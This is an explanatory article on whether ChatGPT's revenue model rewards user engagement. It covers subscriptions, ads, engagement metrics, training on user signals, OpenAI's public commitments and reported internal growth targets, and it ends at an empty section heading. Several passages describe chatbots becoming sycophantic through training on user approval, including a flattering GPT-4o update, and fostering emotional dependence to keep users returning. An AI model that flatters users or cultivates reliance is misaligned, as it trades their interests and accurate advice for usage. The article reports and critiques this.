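# Whether ChatGPT's business model rewards user engagement

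## How ChatGPT earns money and what counts as engagement

ChatGPT is an AI chatbot that OpenAI released in November 2022 as a free research preview. People type or speak to it, and it answers questions, drafts text, makes images and, in recent versions, works through long tasks by itself. OpenAI now sells subscriptions to it, shows advertisements in it and charges businesses to use the underlying models.

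Critics suspect that this business rewards OpenAI for getting people to use ChatGPT more, whether or not the extra use benefits them, and that this incentive influences how ChatGPT behaves. OpenAI denies the most familiar version of the charge. In *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026), the post announcing that it would start testing ads, OpenAI wrote, "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT."

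### Plans, prices and users

ChatGPT has four plans for individuals. The three paid plans run month to month, with no annual option, so a subscriber can leave at the end of any month.

| Plan | US price per month | Ads |
|---|---|---|
| Free | $0 | Yes, in some countries |
| Go | $8 | Yes, in some countries |
| Plus | $20 | No |
| Pro | $100, $200 or $500 | No |

Go reached the United States in January 2026 at $8, and Toolradar's software price tracker, *ChatGPT pricing* (2026), still listed that price in September. OpenAI's *What is ChatGPT Plus?* lists Plus at $20, and its *About ChatGPT Pro tiers* lists the three Pro prices. According to its *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), OpenAI added the $500 level on 29 September 2026 for people who want the largest allowance and a faster version of GPT-6 Astra, one of its most capable models.

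Ads first appeared in ChatGPT on 9 February 2026, in the United States, and OpenAI limits them to the Free and Go plans. Notebookcheck (2026) reported that by 6 August ad booking was open to businesses in Australia, Canada, Japan, Korea, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States. According to OpenAI's *What is ChatGPT Go?*, everyday text chats on both plans are now unlimited apart from safeguards against abuse. In January OpenAI had presented ads as a way to let people use its tools "with fewer usage limits or without having to pay."

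OpenAI also sells Business, Enterprise and Edu accounts, which carry no ads, to employers and schools. Developers pay for the API, which lets their software send requests to OpenAI's models, and they pay more as they send more requests. Subscribers who use up their allowance for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, or for ChatGPT Work, its tool for office tasks, can buy credits to continue, though OpenAI does not sell credits for every kind of chat. In *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar (2026), also counts commerce, meaning purchases that ChatGPT helps people make, among the things that support the free plan.

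Friar put OpenAI's annualized revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) at $2 billion in 2023, $6 billion in 2024 and more than $20 billion in 2025. Muppidi reports in *OpenAI Sees $8 ChatGPT Driving Consumer Subscribers to 122 Million This Year* that most of OpenAI's revenue over three years came from people paying $20 a month. The company expected its cheaper $8 plan to change that share.

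OpenAI said at a press briefing on 2 December 2026 that ChatGPT had about 1.2 billion weekly users and more than 100 million paying subscribers (Faisal, 2026, *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide*). In February, the company had reported more than 900 million weekly users and more than 50 million subscribers, but that subscriber count left out business plans. *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, from the Chinese technology site DoNews, reports more than 9 million paying business users for February, so the total including business users probably rose from about 59 million to about 100 million.

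Growth in the weekly count may have slowed in the autumn. OpenAI claimed more than 1 billion active users at the end of July, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026), and 1.2 billion a week by 5 October, according to *OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT* (2026). The December figure is the same to the nearest hundred million, though rounding could hide considerable growth.

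About one in twelve weekly ChatGPT users pays for a subscription. The rest bring in money only through ads and shopping, or by subscribing later, and OpenAI uses computing power to answer every message they send.

### Measures of engagement

Engagement means how much people use a product, and companies measure it in several ways. Time spent is the minutes a person spends in ChatGPT, and messages are the requests they send. A session is one continuous stretch of use, which software typically treats as over after a set period of inactivity, such as half an hour.

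Daily and weekly active users are the people who use the product at least once in a day or a week. Someone who sends one message counts the same as someone who sends a hundred. Retention is the share of people who stay over a period. If 100 people try ChatGPT in March and 60 of them use it in April, one-month retention is 60 percent. Churn is the share who leave, here 40 percent. For subscribers, staying means continuing to pay, which a person can do for months without opening the app.

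These measures can rank the same users differently. Consider two hypothetical users, Ana and Ben. Ana opens ChatGPT every day for two minutes and asks two questions. Ben opens it only on Sundays, but uses it for three hours and sends 60 messages. Ana is more engaged if engagement is measured by days of use, and Ben is if it is measured by time spent or messages sent.

| Over one week | Ana | Ben |
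|---|---|---|
| Time spent | 14 minutes | 180 minutes |
| Messages | 14 | 60 |
| Sessions | 7 | 1 |
| Days as a daily active user | 7 | 1 |
| Weekly active user | Yes | Yes |

Ben spends almost thirteen times as long on ChatGPT as Ana, but she adds seven times as much to the count of daily active users. Each counts once in the weekly figure. If OpenAI changed the product so that Ben replaced his long Sunday sessions with ten minutes every day, his weekly time would fall from 180 minutes to 70, while his contribution to the daily count would rise sevenfold. A company could therefore work hard to build a daily habit and still truthfully deny that it optimizes for time spent.

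Good service can also lower some measures of engagement while raising others. An answer that is right the first time reduces the number of messages and the time spent, but may bring the person back the next day.

OpenAI tracks at least some of these numbers. Friar wrote in January 2026 that daily and weekly active users were at all-time highs. In June the company released data on its individual plans. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that people use ChatGPT more often and for a wider range of tasks over time.

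With AI agents, OpenAI's costs depend less on how active a person is. In September 2026 OpenAI introduced dots, agents that keep working between conversations on their own cloud computer. A person can spend half a minute sending a dot one message and start a long stretch of computing, while barely using the product as measured by time spent.

### Why engagement measures have a bad name

People's reasons for distrust come from social media. Facebook and YouTube are free to use and earn most of their money from advertising, so they can show more ads when people scroll or watch for longer. They also choose what each person sees next, using software that predicts what that person will click, watch or comment on.

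The measure a platform uses to rank content affects what it promotes. In 2012 YouTube began favoring videos that people watched for longer, because ranking by clicks had rewarded misleading titles. In 2018 Facebook gave more weight to posts that drew comments and shares, but people comment on posts that anger them as well as posts that interest them. Internal documents that Frances Haugen, a former employee, disclosed in 2021 included warnings from Facebook's researchers that the change rewarded outrage.

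Social networks are an imperfect comparison for ChatGPT. ChatGPT has no endless feed of other people's posts, and generating an answer takes far more computing than displaying a photograph, so a long conversation costs OpenAI more than a long scrolling session costs Facebook. But ChatGPT writes its content itself, while a social network mostly decides which existing posts to show. If some measure of use influenced ChatGPT's training, it would affect the wording of the answers.

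### How a chatbot learns to answer

A language model, the kind of software behind ChatGPT, first learns to predict the next word in a very large amount of text. At that stage it can continue a passage, but it has no consistent way of answering questions. In the next stage, called post-training, engineers show the model examples of good answers, then have it write many answers of its own and adjust it toward the better ones. This stage shapes much of what a user would call the chatbot's personality, including its tone, how readily it disagrees and any habit of ending answers with a question.

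The reward signal is a number that tells the computer how good an answer is. It can come from people who compare two answers and pick one, from a second model trained to imitate such choices, or from an automatic check, such as whether a piece of code runs. It can also come from user signals, such as a thumbs up or thumbs down in the app. Training pushes the model toward whatever scored higher, regardless of why. If the people comparing answers tend to prefer long ones, the model will learn to write long answers even when one sentence would be enough.

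Training a model on user approval can make it sycophantic, because people often approve of agreement. A sycophantic model flatters users or agrees with them at the expense of accuracy or the users' interests. For example, it might tell someone that their weak business plan is brilliant. Sycophancy does not necessarily increase use, since flattery may bring some people back and put others off.

An A/B test usually comes later, once a new version exists. The company gives that version to randomly chosen users and compares their behavior with that of the rest. Because the assignment is random, the company can attribute a large enough difference between the groups to the change.

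Comparing large groups of users can reveal very small effects. Suppose each group has a million people and about half of them return the next day. The two return rates would rarely differ by more than about 0.14 percentage points by chance, so a gap of 0.2 points would stand out. Across 1.2 billion users, 0.2 points is 2.4 million people.

The test does not alter the model. But if managers release whichever version brings more people back, their choice shapes ChatGPT according to usage, even when usage was not part of any reward signal.

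### Three questions inside the title

Whether ChatGPT's business model rewards engagement is three separate questions, and people often treat evidence on one as if it settled another.

More use can raise or lower OpenAI's profit. Under a flat subscription, an extra message brings in no revenue, but OpenAI pays for the computing needed to produce the response, known as the inference cost. In any single month, the most profitable subscriber is therefore one who never uses the product. Over a year, subscribers who use ChatGPT may be more profitable, because those who never open it have little reason to keep paying. Ads can also make use more profitable, since a longer conversation has more places to show them. Determining the overall effect would require data on revenue and inference cost per user, broken down by how heavily people use the product, along with renewal rates.

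Friar's account is much broader. She writes that "Adoption drives revenue" and that, as use turns into habit, its predictability strengthens the company's economics. This is direct evidence that OpenAI's finance chief sees commercial value in habitual use, but her figures do not show that heavier use by each person makes OpenAI more money. OpenAI's computing capacity, which she measures by its power demand, grew from 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 to 0.6 in 2024 and about 1.9 in 2025. Her revenue figures work out to roughly $10 billion per gigawatt in each year. Revenue therefore rose about as fast as capacity, but the totals combine new users with heavier use by existing ones, and computing for research with computing for answers.

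Tracking usage doesn't show that managers set targets for it, because a company has to forecast demand just to have enough computers ready. Evidence of a target would be a planning document, a team's written goals, the terms of a bonus, or testimony from staff about which numbers decided whether a feature was released. The evidence would also need to show which measure was targeted, since a target for daily active users is compatible with OpenAI's denial about time spent.

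ChatGPT's training and product design can raise use whether or not OpenAI intends them to. Descriptions of the reward signals and the A/B results behind particular releases would help show whether they do. Outside researchers can also run experiments in which people talk to versions that differ in one respect, then compare how long they stay and how often they return. Rising use is weak evidence by itself, because a more helpful chatbot attracts more use. The trend in OpenAI's June data is consistent with better answers, habit or deliberate nudging.

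Answering yes to one of these questions does not mean the answer to the others is yes. Young companies sometimes spend years trying to gain daily users while losing money. A model trained on thumbs-up ratings could become more compelling even if no manager had asked for more use and the company lost money on every extra message.

Some of the missing figures would become public if OpenAI listed its shares on a US stock exchange. It would have to publish a prospectus with audited accounts, and consumer internet companies usually include the usage measures they use to judge their business. On 8 June 2026 OpenAI announced that it had confidentially submitted an S-1, the registration form that contains the prospectus. According to CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*, the company said it had not decided when to list because some of its plans were "likely easier as a private company."

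US rules let a company keep such a draft private until 15 days before it starts presenting the offer to investors. In September, chief executive Sam Altman said OpenAI would not rush (Estrada, 2026, *OpenAI’s IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount*). By 1 December, the expected date of the IPO had moved to the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes (2026, *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues*). OpenAI had not published a prospectus by early December, so the usage measures it plans to show shareholders remain unknown.

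## What OpenAI says it optimizes ChatGPT for

Until OpenAI publishes a prospectus, outsiders have to rely largely on its own statements about its aims. The fullest is *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), posted on 4 August. OpenAI wrote that it cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether people leave having done what they came for. It added that spending less time in ChatGPT is often a sign that the product worked, and that some features can finish a job, such as booking a doctor's appointment, while the person is away from the app.

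OpenAI said it does "pay attention to whether you return daily, weekly, or monthly," reasoning that people come back to something useful. It also argued that being useful brings in revenue, because people whom ChatGPT helps will want it to do more for them and will subscribe for the long term.

Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, had made much the same case a month earlier, on a podcast that OpenAI (2025) published on 1 July. When the host raised the comparison with social networks, Turley replied that people mostly use ChatGPT to get things done, so a better version needs fewer exchanges. He said time spent is "very much not the thing we optimize for." He also said OpenAI does care about long-term retention, and that someone who comes back three months later shows that "we did something right."

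In mid-August Turley told Alex Heath, in *The head of ChatGPT on AI attachment, ads, and what’s next*, that OpenAI had no particular incentive to maximize people's time. He said that the product was free, that people who liked it subscribed, and that "there's no other angle there."

### How the claim changed when ads arrived

OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman said in July 2025 that he was "not totally against" ads, according to Digiday. On 16 January 2026 Fidji Simo, whom OpenAI had hired to run its applications business, announced the company's first ad test and five principles for it. Under the principle called "Long-term value", OpenAI denied that it optimizes for time spent and wrote, "We prioritize user trust and user experience over revenue."

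Turley had argued that OpenAI's incentives were already good. Simo instead promised to manage an incentive that he had said did not exist. She wrote in OpenAI's post that starting the ad business with these principles in place "can align our incentives with what people want from ChatGPT." She added that OpenAI's long-term focus remained on products that people and businesses would pay for.

Four days later, a column in Advisor Perspectives (2026) argued that the pledge on time spent would be harder to keep than the one on personal data. It interpreted the pledge to mean that OpenAI would not prompt the model to keep people engaged for as long as possible or try to maximize the time they spent looking at ads. Simo's career gave critics another reason for suspicion. Digiday noted that she had spent a decade at Meta, where she began by launching ads in Facebook's news feed and eventually led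 the Facebook app. She would know well how ads and time spent are connected, but her background is not evidence of what OpenAI optimizes ChatGPT for.

OpenAI's later posts on advertising are less specific. When it began testing ads, OpenAI reused the heading "Long-term value" for two paragraphs on how ads help people discover products, and neither mentions time spent. In a 26 March update to *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI reported "no impact on consumer trust metrics" and said that few people dismissed the ads, but gave no figures for either result. In a later post, *Expanding access to AI with ChatGPT Ads*, it promises further growth "while staying true to our principles."

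OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec*, published on 25 March 2026, made a more significant change of wording. The Model Spec is OpenAI's public set of rules for how its models should behave. OpenAI described one part of it as a commitment to optimize responses for user benefit and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site." The January principle did not include the qualifier "non-beneficial." Under the March wording, OpenAI could train ChatGPT to hold longer conversations if OpenAI judged them beneficial.

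The qualifier is sensible, because someone practicing Spanish may want an hour of conversation, and a good tutor wouldn't rush them off after five minutes. But it makes the claim much harder to check, because someone has to decide which minutes are beneficial, and OpenAI's post offers no test for that. The phrase is a single clause in a long article about a different document, so it may just be loosely worded. OpenAI did not present it as a replacement for the January principle.

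### What the Model Spec tells the model to do

The Model Spec section that OpenAI was describing is called "No other objectives." OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* date it to September 2025. It has "root" authority, so neither users nor developers can override it. In the 27 October version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the section prohibits the model from adopting goals beyond the Spec and the instructions that apply to the conversation. The forbidden goals listed include revenue and upselling for OpenAI. Time spent is not listed, although OpenAI says the list is incomplete.

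In one example of how the rule should work, a free-plan user who is short of money is curious about upgrading and mostly wants quick coding hints and help with emails. The model should compare the plans and say that the free one may be enough, rather than tell the user that they should definitely upgrade. It may still recommend a paid plan when one clearly fits the user's needs.

A rule about the model's goals doesn't cover habits that the model picks up in training, such as a style that keeps people talking. OpenAI partly addresses this in the March article, where it says that some of the Spec's commitments concern its own intentions in training. It also says that the Spec describes the model and not the whole product, which includes features such as memory. If OpenAI designed a button to lengthen visits, it would break the January promise without violating the Spec.

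On sycophancy, OpenAI compares the assistant in the October version of the Spec to a conscientious employee who doesn't say yes to everything. The assistant may politely push back when a request runs against the user's best interests, while respecting the user's final decision. In its March article, OpenAI adds that the model should be warm without telling white lies that amount to sycophancy. It lists avoiding sycophancy among the Spec's defaults, which users and developers can change.

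The rule on dependence is stricter. In October 2025 OpenAI added a root-level section called "Respect real-world ties." According to the release notes, the section discourages language or behavior that could contribute to isolation or emotional reliance on the assistant, even when someone sees it as a kind of companion. This rule could reduce use of ChatGPT, since a lonely person who takes its advice and calls a friend may open the app less often. The latest update, on 18 August 2026, clarified how the model should relate to teenagers, and OpenAI mentions no change to the rules on revenue or engagement in its summary.

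### Duration and return lead to different products

Across its statements, OpenAI rejects time spent as a measure of engagement but accepts how often people return. This choice affects what a product team would build.

If someone asks ChatGPT to plan a week of dinners, a team that wanted longer visits might have it ask a dozen questions first and then keep offering variations. A team that wanted daily visits might have it quickly give only tonight's recipe and offer to choose tomorrow's when the person comes back. The second design could take less of the person's time over the week but still make them open the app seven times instead of once. Most people would probably be best served by getting the whole plan at once, which would do poorly on both visit length and daily visits.

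Retention does have an advantage over time spent as a guide to quality. A chatbot that wastes people's time has high usage for a while, but annoyed users eventually leave, which lowers retention.

The period over which return is measured also matters, because a daily count rewards habits more than a monthly one does. Many useful tasks don't need doing every day. Someone who uses ChatGPT only for their tax return and a yearly insurance renewal may be very well served and still never count as a daily user. OpenAI says it looks at whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, but doesn't say how much weight it gives to each.

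### Does coming back show that ChatGPT helped?

OpenAI's argument has four steps:

1. People whom ChatGPT helps are more likely to come back.
2. People whom it does not help mostly stop using it.
3. A higher return rate therefore means that ChatGPT is helping more.
4. People who keep finding it helpful subscribe, so OpenAI earns more by helping them.

The first step is plausible, and critics have little reason to dispute it. OpenAI doesn't state the second step, but the conclusion about return rates depends on it. People also come back out of habit, because they enjoy flattery, or because they have become dependent on ChatGPT.

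Suppose 1,000 people try ChatGPT. It helps 500 of them, and 400 of those return. It doesn't help the other 500, but 200 of them return because they like how it talks to them. The return rate is 60 percent. OpenAI then releases a more flattering version, and the number of people who return without having been helped rises to 300. The return rate rises to 70 percent, although ChatGPT still helps 500 people.

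If OpenAI only monitored the return rate, returns driven by flattery would make the measure misleading, but if staff used the rate to choose between versions of ChatGPT, they would pick the flattering one. OpenAI says it "pays attention" to whether users return, and Turley said that it "cares" about retention, but these statements don't establish that staff choose versions this way.

OpenAI executives have described ways in which ChatGPT can please people without helping them. On the July podcast, chief research officer Mark Chen acknowledged that training on thumbs-up ratings can make a model more sycophantic if the balance is wrong, and said he did not think this was a good long-term outcome. Turley told Heath that people calling ChatGPT their only and best friend felt like a side effect, not something he had wanted to build. Altman had written that OpenAI had been tracking such attachment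 for about a year.

Turley's three-month test screens out some false signs of usefulness. Novelty wears off in three months, and one pleasant answer is unlikely to bring someone back after that long. But habit and dependence, the false signs that worry critics most, can grow stronger over the same period, so the test does not screen them out.

OpenAI's handling of GPT-4o in August 2025 is some evidence that it doesn't simply follow its usage figures. After it replaced the model with GPT-5, some users protested that they had lost a friend. Turley said usage and growth looked good after the switch, but OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for Plus subscribers anyway. He explained that the data might not capture how the heaviest users felt, and warned that chasing near-term metrics can "run a product into the ground." But the decision doesn't show that OpenAI put users' wellbeing first, because it restored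 a model to which some people had become attached, for customers who could cancel at the end of the month.

### The missing measure of usefulness

OpenAI answers the objection by saying that it is learning to measure usefulness more directly. After withdrawing an overly flattering update in April 2025, it wrote in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it was changing its use of feedback to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction." In the August post, it said it was improving how it measured "real-world usefulness over the long term." Usefulness is a better aim than satisfaction, since a person can be satisfied for months with a chatbot that agrees with their mistakes.

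OpenAI does not appear to have published a measure of long-term usefulness. None of its statements on what it optimizes for defines the term, explains how staff would measure it or gives a result. It has reported how closely its models follow the Model Spec in test scenarios, putting overall compliance at 72 percent for GPT-4o, 89 percent for GPT-5 Thinking and 87 percent for the later GPT-5.4 Thinking. But a model could follow every rule in the Spec without improving anyone's life. OpenAI also said in *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* that it would add emotional reliance to its standard safety tests for new models. That should help it catch one bad reason people return to ChatGPT, but it doesn't measure whether they benefit.

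OpenAI could get a more convincing measure by asking a random sample of users, some weeks after a conversation, whether the advice had worked or the problem had stayed solved. It could do this for two versions of ChatGPT in an A/B test and compare the answers with each version's return rate. If the version that solved more problems also had the higher return rate across many tests, OpenAI would have good evidence for using return rate as a guide.

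### What would contradict OpenAI

Few observations about use bear directly on OpenAI's claims.

| Observation | Contradicts the denial about time spent? | Contradicts the claim that return shows usefulness? |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per user rises | No | No |
| A product team has a target for minutes per user | Yes | No |
| Training rewards longer conversations, whatever the result | Yes | No |
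| A new version brings people back more but solves no more of their problems | No | Yes |
| A new version solves more problems but people return less | No | Yes |
| OpenAI sets a goal for daily active users | No | No |

OpenAI can also record time spent without contradicting itself, because it has to know how long someone has been chatting to show the break reminders it introduced in August 2025. Even if staff or training did favor longer use, OpenAI could cite its March wording and argue that it was counting only beneficial time.

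It is less clear whether OpenAI's statements rule out a target for messages per person, which would probably lengthen visits. OpenAI's dismissal of "time spent or clicks" in the August post suggests that it would reject such a target in principle, but the January promise covers only time.

OpenAI's promise to put trust above revenue matters only when the two conflict, so testing it requires evidence from such a conflict. An internal document showing that staff released a change to make money, even though they expected it to damage trust, would contradict the promise. Unchanged trust figures during a small ad test are consistent with the promise, but they don't show what OpenAI would do if trust fell while ad revenue rose.

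## Usage targets inside OpenAI

Nick Turley told Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) on the record that in early 2023, a few months after ChatGPT's release, OpenAI hired an audience measurement company, which it later bought, to track how often people used ChatGPT each hour, day, week and month. His account appears in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation for which the reporters interviewed more than 40 current and former employees.

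Turley said this was "controversial at the time." OpenAI's staff were used to judging their work by how impressive a demonstration was, and he recalled colleagues asking why it would matter whether people used ChatGPT. By April 2025, the daily or weekly return rate had become an important measure for his team. That month, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that had brought more people back daily in an A/B test, even though the staff responsible for ChatGPT's tone had doubts about the update.

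*As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off* (Low, 2025), which reposts a Wall Street Journal article, reports that OpenAI employees could see daily active users on internal dashboards and that the company promoted the figures in town-hall meetings and on Slack. The company also tracked how much GPT-4o added to the count, and one person who had worked on the model called the increase a "wow" bump. The sources are anonymous, and none of this amounts to a target, but employees would have had little doubt that their managers wanted the number to rise.

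OpenAI also measures time spent. According to TBPN Digest's *OpenAI CFO acknowledges ChatGPT growth slowdown tied to content restrictions* (2025), Sarah Friar told investors on a private call that time spent had declined slightly after OpenAI tightened its content rules in August. The digest summarizes a report by Alex Heath, who relied on someone on the call. BGR's *ChatGPT Will Support Adult Content In December* attributes the same disclosure to The Information, a technology news site. Friar was answering a question about outside data that showed stalled growth. Neither account mentions a goal for time spent.

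Outside data suggested a much larger fall, at least in the United States. The app analytics firm Apptopia estimated in *ChatGPT slowdown; maybe they should have deployed a Vibe Nano Banana?* that Americans' daily time in ChatGPT fell 27 percent, from 28 minutes on 30 July 2025 to 20.5 minutes by late October. It also estimated that the number of daily users had been flat since mid-September.

### The October "Code Orange"

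OpenAI grades urgent internal problems by urgency as yellow, orange or red, according to Search Engine Land's *OpenAI hits pause on ChatGPT ads as CEO declares a ‘code red’*. In the spring of 2025, OpenAI declared a code orange over sycophancy and assigned more resources to the problem, according to the Journal article that Low reposted. In October, executives declared another code orange to speed up ChatGPT's growth.

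Hill and Valentino-DeVries, citing four employees with access to OpenAI's Slack, report that Turley told all staff in October that the company faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the new, safer version of the chatbot was not connecting with users. His message linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily active users by 5 percent by the end of the year. The reporters paraphrase the remark about the safer version, so it is unclear whether Turley himself described the problem as a side effect of safety work.

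The 5 percent goal was modest compared with OpenAI's earlier growth. Weekly users had grown from 250 million in September 2024 to more than 800 million in the autumn of 2025, or about 9 percent a month on average. The new goal, which was for daily users, required about 2 percent a month. OpenAI probably wouldn't have needed to declare an emergency to reach it if the company were still growing at its old pace, though daily and weekly counts can grow at different rates.

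Much of the pressure came from Google. Its Gemini chatbot grew from 450 million monthly users in July 2025 to 650 million in October, helped by an image generator called Nano Banana, and its app briefly replaced ChatGPT at the top of the app store. These figures make Gemini look closer to ChatGPT than it was, because they count monthly users while ChatGPT's count weekly users. Still, *ChatGPT’s market share is slipping as Google and rivals close the gap* (Nolan, 2026) reported in February 2026 that ChatGPT was losing share both on the web and in apps.

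### The December "code red"

On 1 December 2025 Sam Altman sent staff a memo declaring a "code red". The memo is better documented than Turley's message, although news reports quote only short passages. The Wall Street Journal obtained it, and The Information also reported on it. Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025) cites a person familiar with the memo, who said Altman had called for a "surge" to improve ChatGPT.

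Altman wanted ChatGPT to be faster, more reliable, more personalized and able to answer a wider range of questions. Managers held daily calls and temporarily moved people between teams. To free up staff, Altman delayed work on advertising, on AI agents for health and shopping, and on Pulse, a personal assistant that prepares a daily digest. He also told employees to pause side projects, such as the video generator Sora, for eight weeks.

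Most of these improvements would help users regardless of their effect on usage. The contentious part was Altman's call for "better use of user signals", such as thumbs-up ratings. According to the Journal article that Low reposted, he called improving the model this way the company's top priority and said that OpenAI should, for example, lead rankings like LM Arena, a website where people put the same question to two AI models and vote for the answer they prefer. Google's Gemini 3 had overtaken OpenAI there in November.

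An LM Arena vote shows which answer someone liked at that moment, not whether the answer was right or whether the person will use the same chatbot tomorrow. In the passages the Journal quotes, Altman therefore asks for a model that people prefer and does not mention daily users. The Journal itself makes the connection to daily users, reporting that earlier training on user signals had significantly raised their number and that Altman believed OpenAI could now get this benefit without the worst of the harm. An OpenAI spokeswoman told the Journal that the company balances user feedback with expert review and testing so that it can make ChatGPT warmer without making it too agreeable.

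The Journal reports that Friar and Fidji Simo, then head of applications, had pushed for more resources for ChatGPT, while researchers favored more advanced systems that did less for everyday chats. The spokeswoman denied that the two aims conflicted. But several employees told The Information that most ChatGPT users no longer seemed to care when the model got smarter. One said that in earlier years usage had surged after every big upgrade. If smarter models no longer attracted users, managers who wanted growth had more reason to work on speed, personalization and tone.

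The pause in advertising was brief, with the first ads appearing ten weeks after the memo. It still shows that when Altman had to choose, he put improving ChatGPT ahead of a new source of revenue. He may have done so out of concern for users, but a company planning to rely partly on ad revenue would also want to secure its audience first.

### Whether OpenAI met its goals

OpenAI has not published its number of daily users or said whether it met the 5 percent goal. The closest it has come is Friar's statement on 18 January 2026 that daily and weekly users continued to reach all-time highs. That rules out a lasting decline, but a rise of either 1 percent or 10 percent could have produced a record for daily users.

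Outside estimates do not settle it either. *OpenAI's 'Code Red' Hasn't Revived ChatGPT's Flatlining Growth* (Media, Ads + Commerce, 2026) cites figures for total visits and app sessions from the analytics firm Sensor Tower. Worldwide, they rose 20 percent between July 2025 and the spring of 2026, but only 3 percent after the start of the year, which implies growth of about 16 or 17 percent in the second half of 2025. Some of that growth came before October, and sessions can rise without any change in the number of daily visitors. In the United States, sessions were 2 percent lower than in July 2025.

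OpenAI missed a more ambitious goal of one billion weekly users by the end of 2025, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarized in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026). The Information reported that ChatGPT had 910 million early in 2026. On 28 July, citing figures that OpenAI had shared internally, it reported that ChatGPT was only then approaching one billion. Three days later OpenAI announced that it had passed one billion active users, but the news agency AFP noted that this total included people using its other products, such as Codex.

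| Date | ChatGPT's weekly users |
|---|---|
| September 2024 | 250 million |
| Autumn 2025 | More than 800 million |
| End of 2025 (goal) | 1 billion |
| Early 2026 | 910 million |
| 28 July 2026 | Just under 1 billion |
| 29 September 2026 | 1.2 billion |

ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users in September, according to OpenAI figures reported in ПРАЙМ's *Число еженедельных пользователей ChatGPT достигло 1,2 миллиарда человек* (2026). It had taken about five months to grow from 900 million in late February to just under a billion, then gained about 200 million in the next two months.

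Altman had sounded more confident in February. According to Reuters' *OpenAI CEO says ChatGPT back to over 10% monthly growth, CNBC reports* (2026), he told employees on Slack that ChatGPT was again growing by more than 10 percent a month. At that rate, 910 million weekly users would have grown to a billion in about a month. Either growth soon slowed, or he was referring to a measure other than weekly users.

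In Bloomberg's *OpenAI CFO Sees ‘Vertical Wall of Demand’ for Products* (2026), Friar responded to the report of missed goals by saying that OpenAI was beating its plan "at the highest level", but she declined to say that it had met every target.

### Goals and managers in 2026

OpenAI's long-range forecasts are much larger. Reuters' *OpenAI projects 220 million paying ChatGPT users by 2030, The Information Reports* (2025) describes a projection of 2.6 billion weekly users by 2030, of whom 8.5 percent would subscribe. Early in 2026, OpenAI's leaders expected 2.75 billion, according to The Information. A 2030 forecast does not set a product team's monthly work, but managers will be under pressure to increase growth if it falls short, because OpenAI has signed very large contracts for computing. The Journal reported in April that Friar had told other leaders she worried about paying for future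 contracts if revenue did not grow fast enough.

The managers responsible for ChatGPT changed during the year. Simo moved to a part-time advisory role in July because of a chronic illness (Stanciuc, *Fidji Simo steps down from OpenAI’s number two job*, 2026), and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, took over the ChatGPT product business (PYMNTS, *Greg Brockman Takes Over OpenAI Product Business After Fidji Simo’s Departure*, 2026). In August, the Financial Times counted nearly six reorganizations since January, according to 凤凰网科技's *万亿IPO前夜的OpenAI* (2026). Altman had told staff to cut back on side projects and concentrate on ChatGPT and on competing with the AI company Anthropic for business customers.

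No later goal for daily users appears to have leaked. OpenAI has begun to publicly cite how much each person uses ChatGPT. Friar wrote in OpenAI's *Building abundant intelligence* (2026) that people send roughly 50 percent more messages a day six months after signing up. She repeated the finding in *The Work Now Within Reach* (2026) and added that OpenAI's business model "lets us earn revenue as that use grows."

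The 50 percent figure may overstate how much individual habits change. If OpenAI counted only people who were still active after six months, the average would rise simply because light users had left. But OpenAI still presents more messages per person as a success, although in August 2025 it had contrasted its aims with those of products that count clicks.

### Does a goal for daily users contradict OpenAI?

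A target for daily users is consistent with OpenAI's denial about time spent and with its August 2025 statement that it pays attention to whether people return. But "pay attention" is a mild description of a numerical goal with a deadline, which the whole company received two months later. Employees who have to raise the number may do so in ways that don't make ChatGPT more useful.

OpenAI could have met the goal without existing users opening ChatGPT more often. Suppose 800 million people use it each week, on an average of three and a half days. That makes 400 million daily users, so a 5 percent increase would add 20 million. OpenAI could get there by attracting 40 million more weekly users with the same habits, perhaps by launching in new countries or improving search. Or its existing users could each open ChatGPT on one extra day about every six weeks. The dashboard would show the same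 increase whether it came from ordinary growth or from the habit-building that worries critics.

Turley's diagnosis is more troubling than the number, because if the safer model was failing to connect with users, one obvious way to bring them back was to make it warmer, which could undo some of what had made it safer. The Information reported that OpenAI's leaders told investors growth had recovered thanks to GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which had warmer personalities and were better at workplace tasks. This is good evidence that the leaders believed tone affects growth, though they did not separate its effect from that of the improvement at workplace tasks.

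The evidence that the 5 percent goal caused the change in tone is weaker. Users had complained about GPT-5's coldness since August, so OpenAI had reason to respond even without a target. It also kept working on safety, and in the month of the Code Orange it said it had reduced responses that fell short of its own mental health guidance by 65 percent. Platformer's *OpenAI is a normal company now* (2025) nevertheless concludes that growth and engagement were increasingly "winning arguments" inside the company. Casey Newton, who wrote the article, discloses that his boyfriend works at Anthropic.

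OpenAI describes its aim as "healthy engagement". Its spokeswoman Hannah Wong told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the company builds ChatGPT to help people "thrive and reach their goals", and gave its usual reason for tracking whether they return. But a count of daily users does not show whether their use is healthy. The 5 percent goal was one of several in Turley's memo, and the others are not public. If they included limits on sycophancy or emotional reliance, the memo would fit OpenAI's description much better.

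## How subscription revenue depends on use

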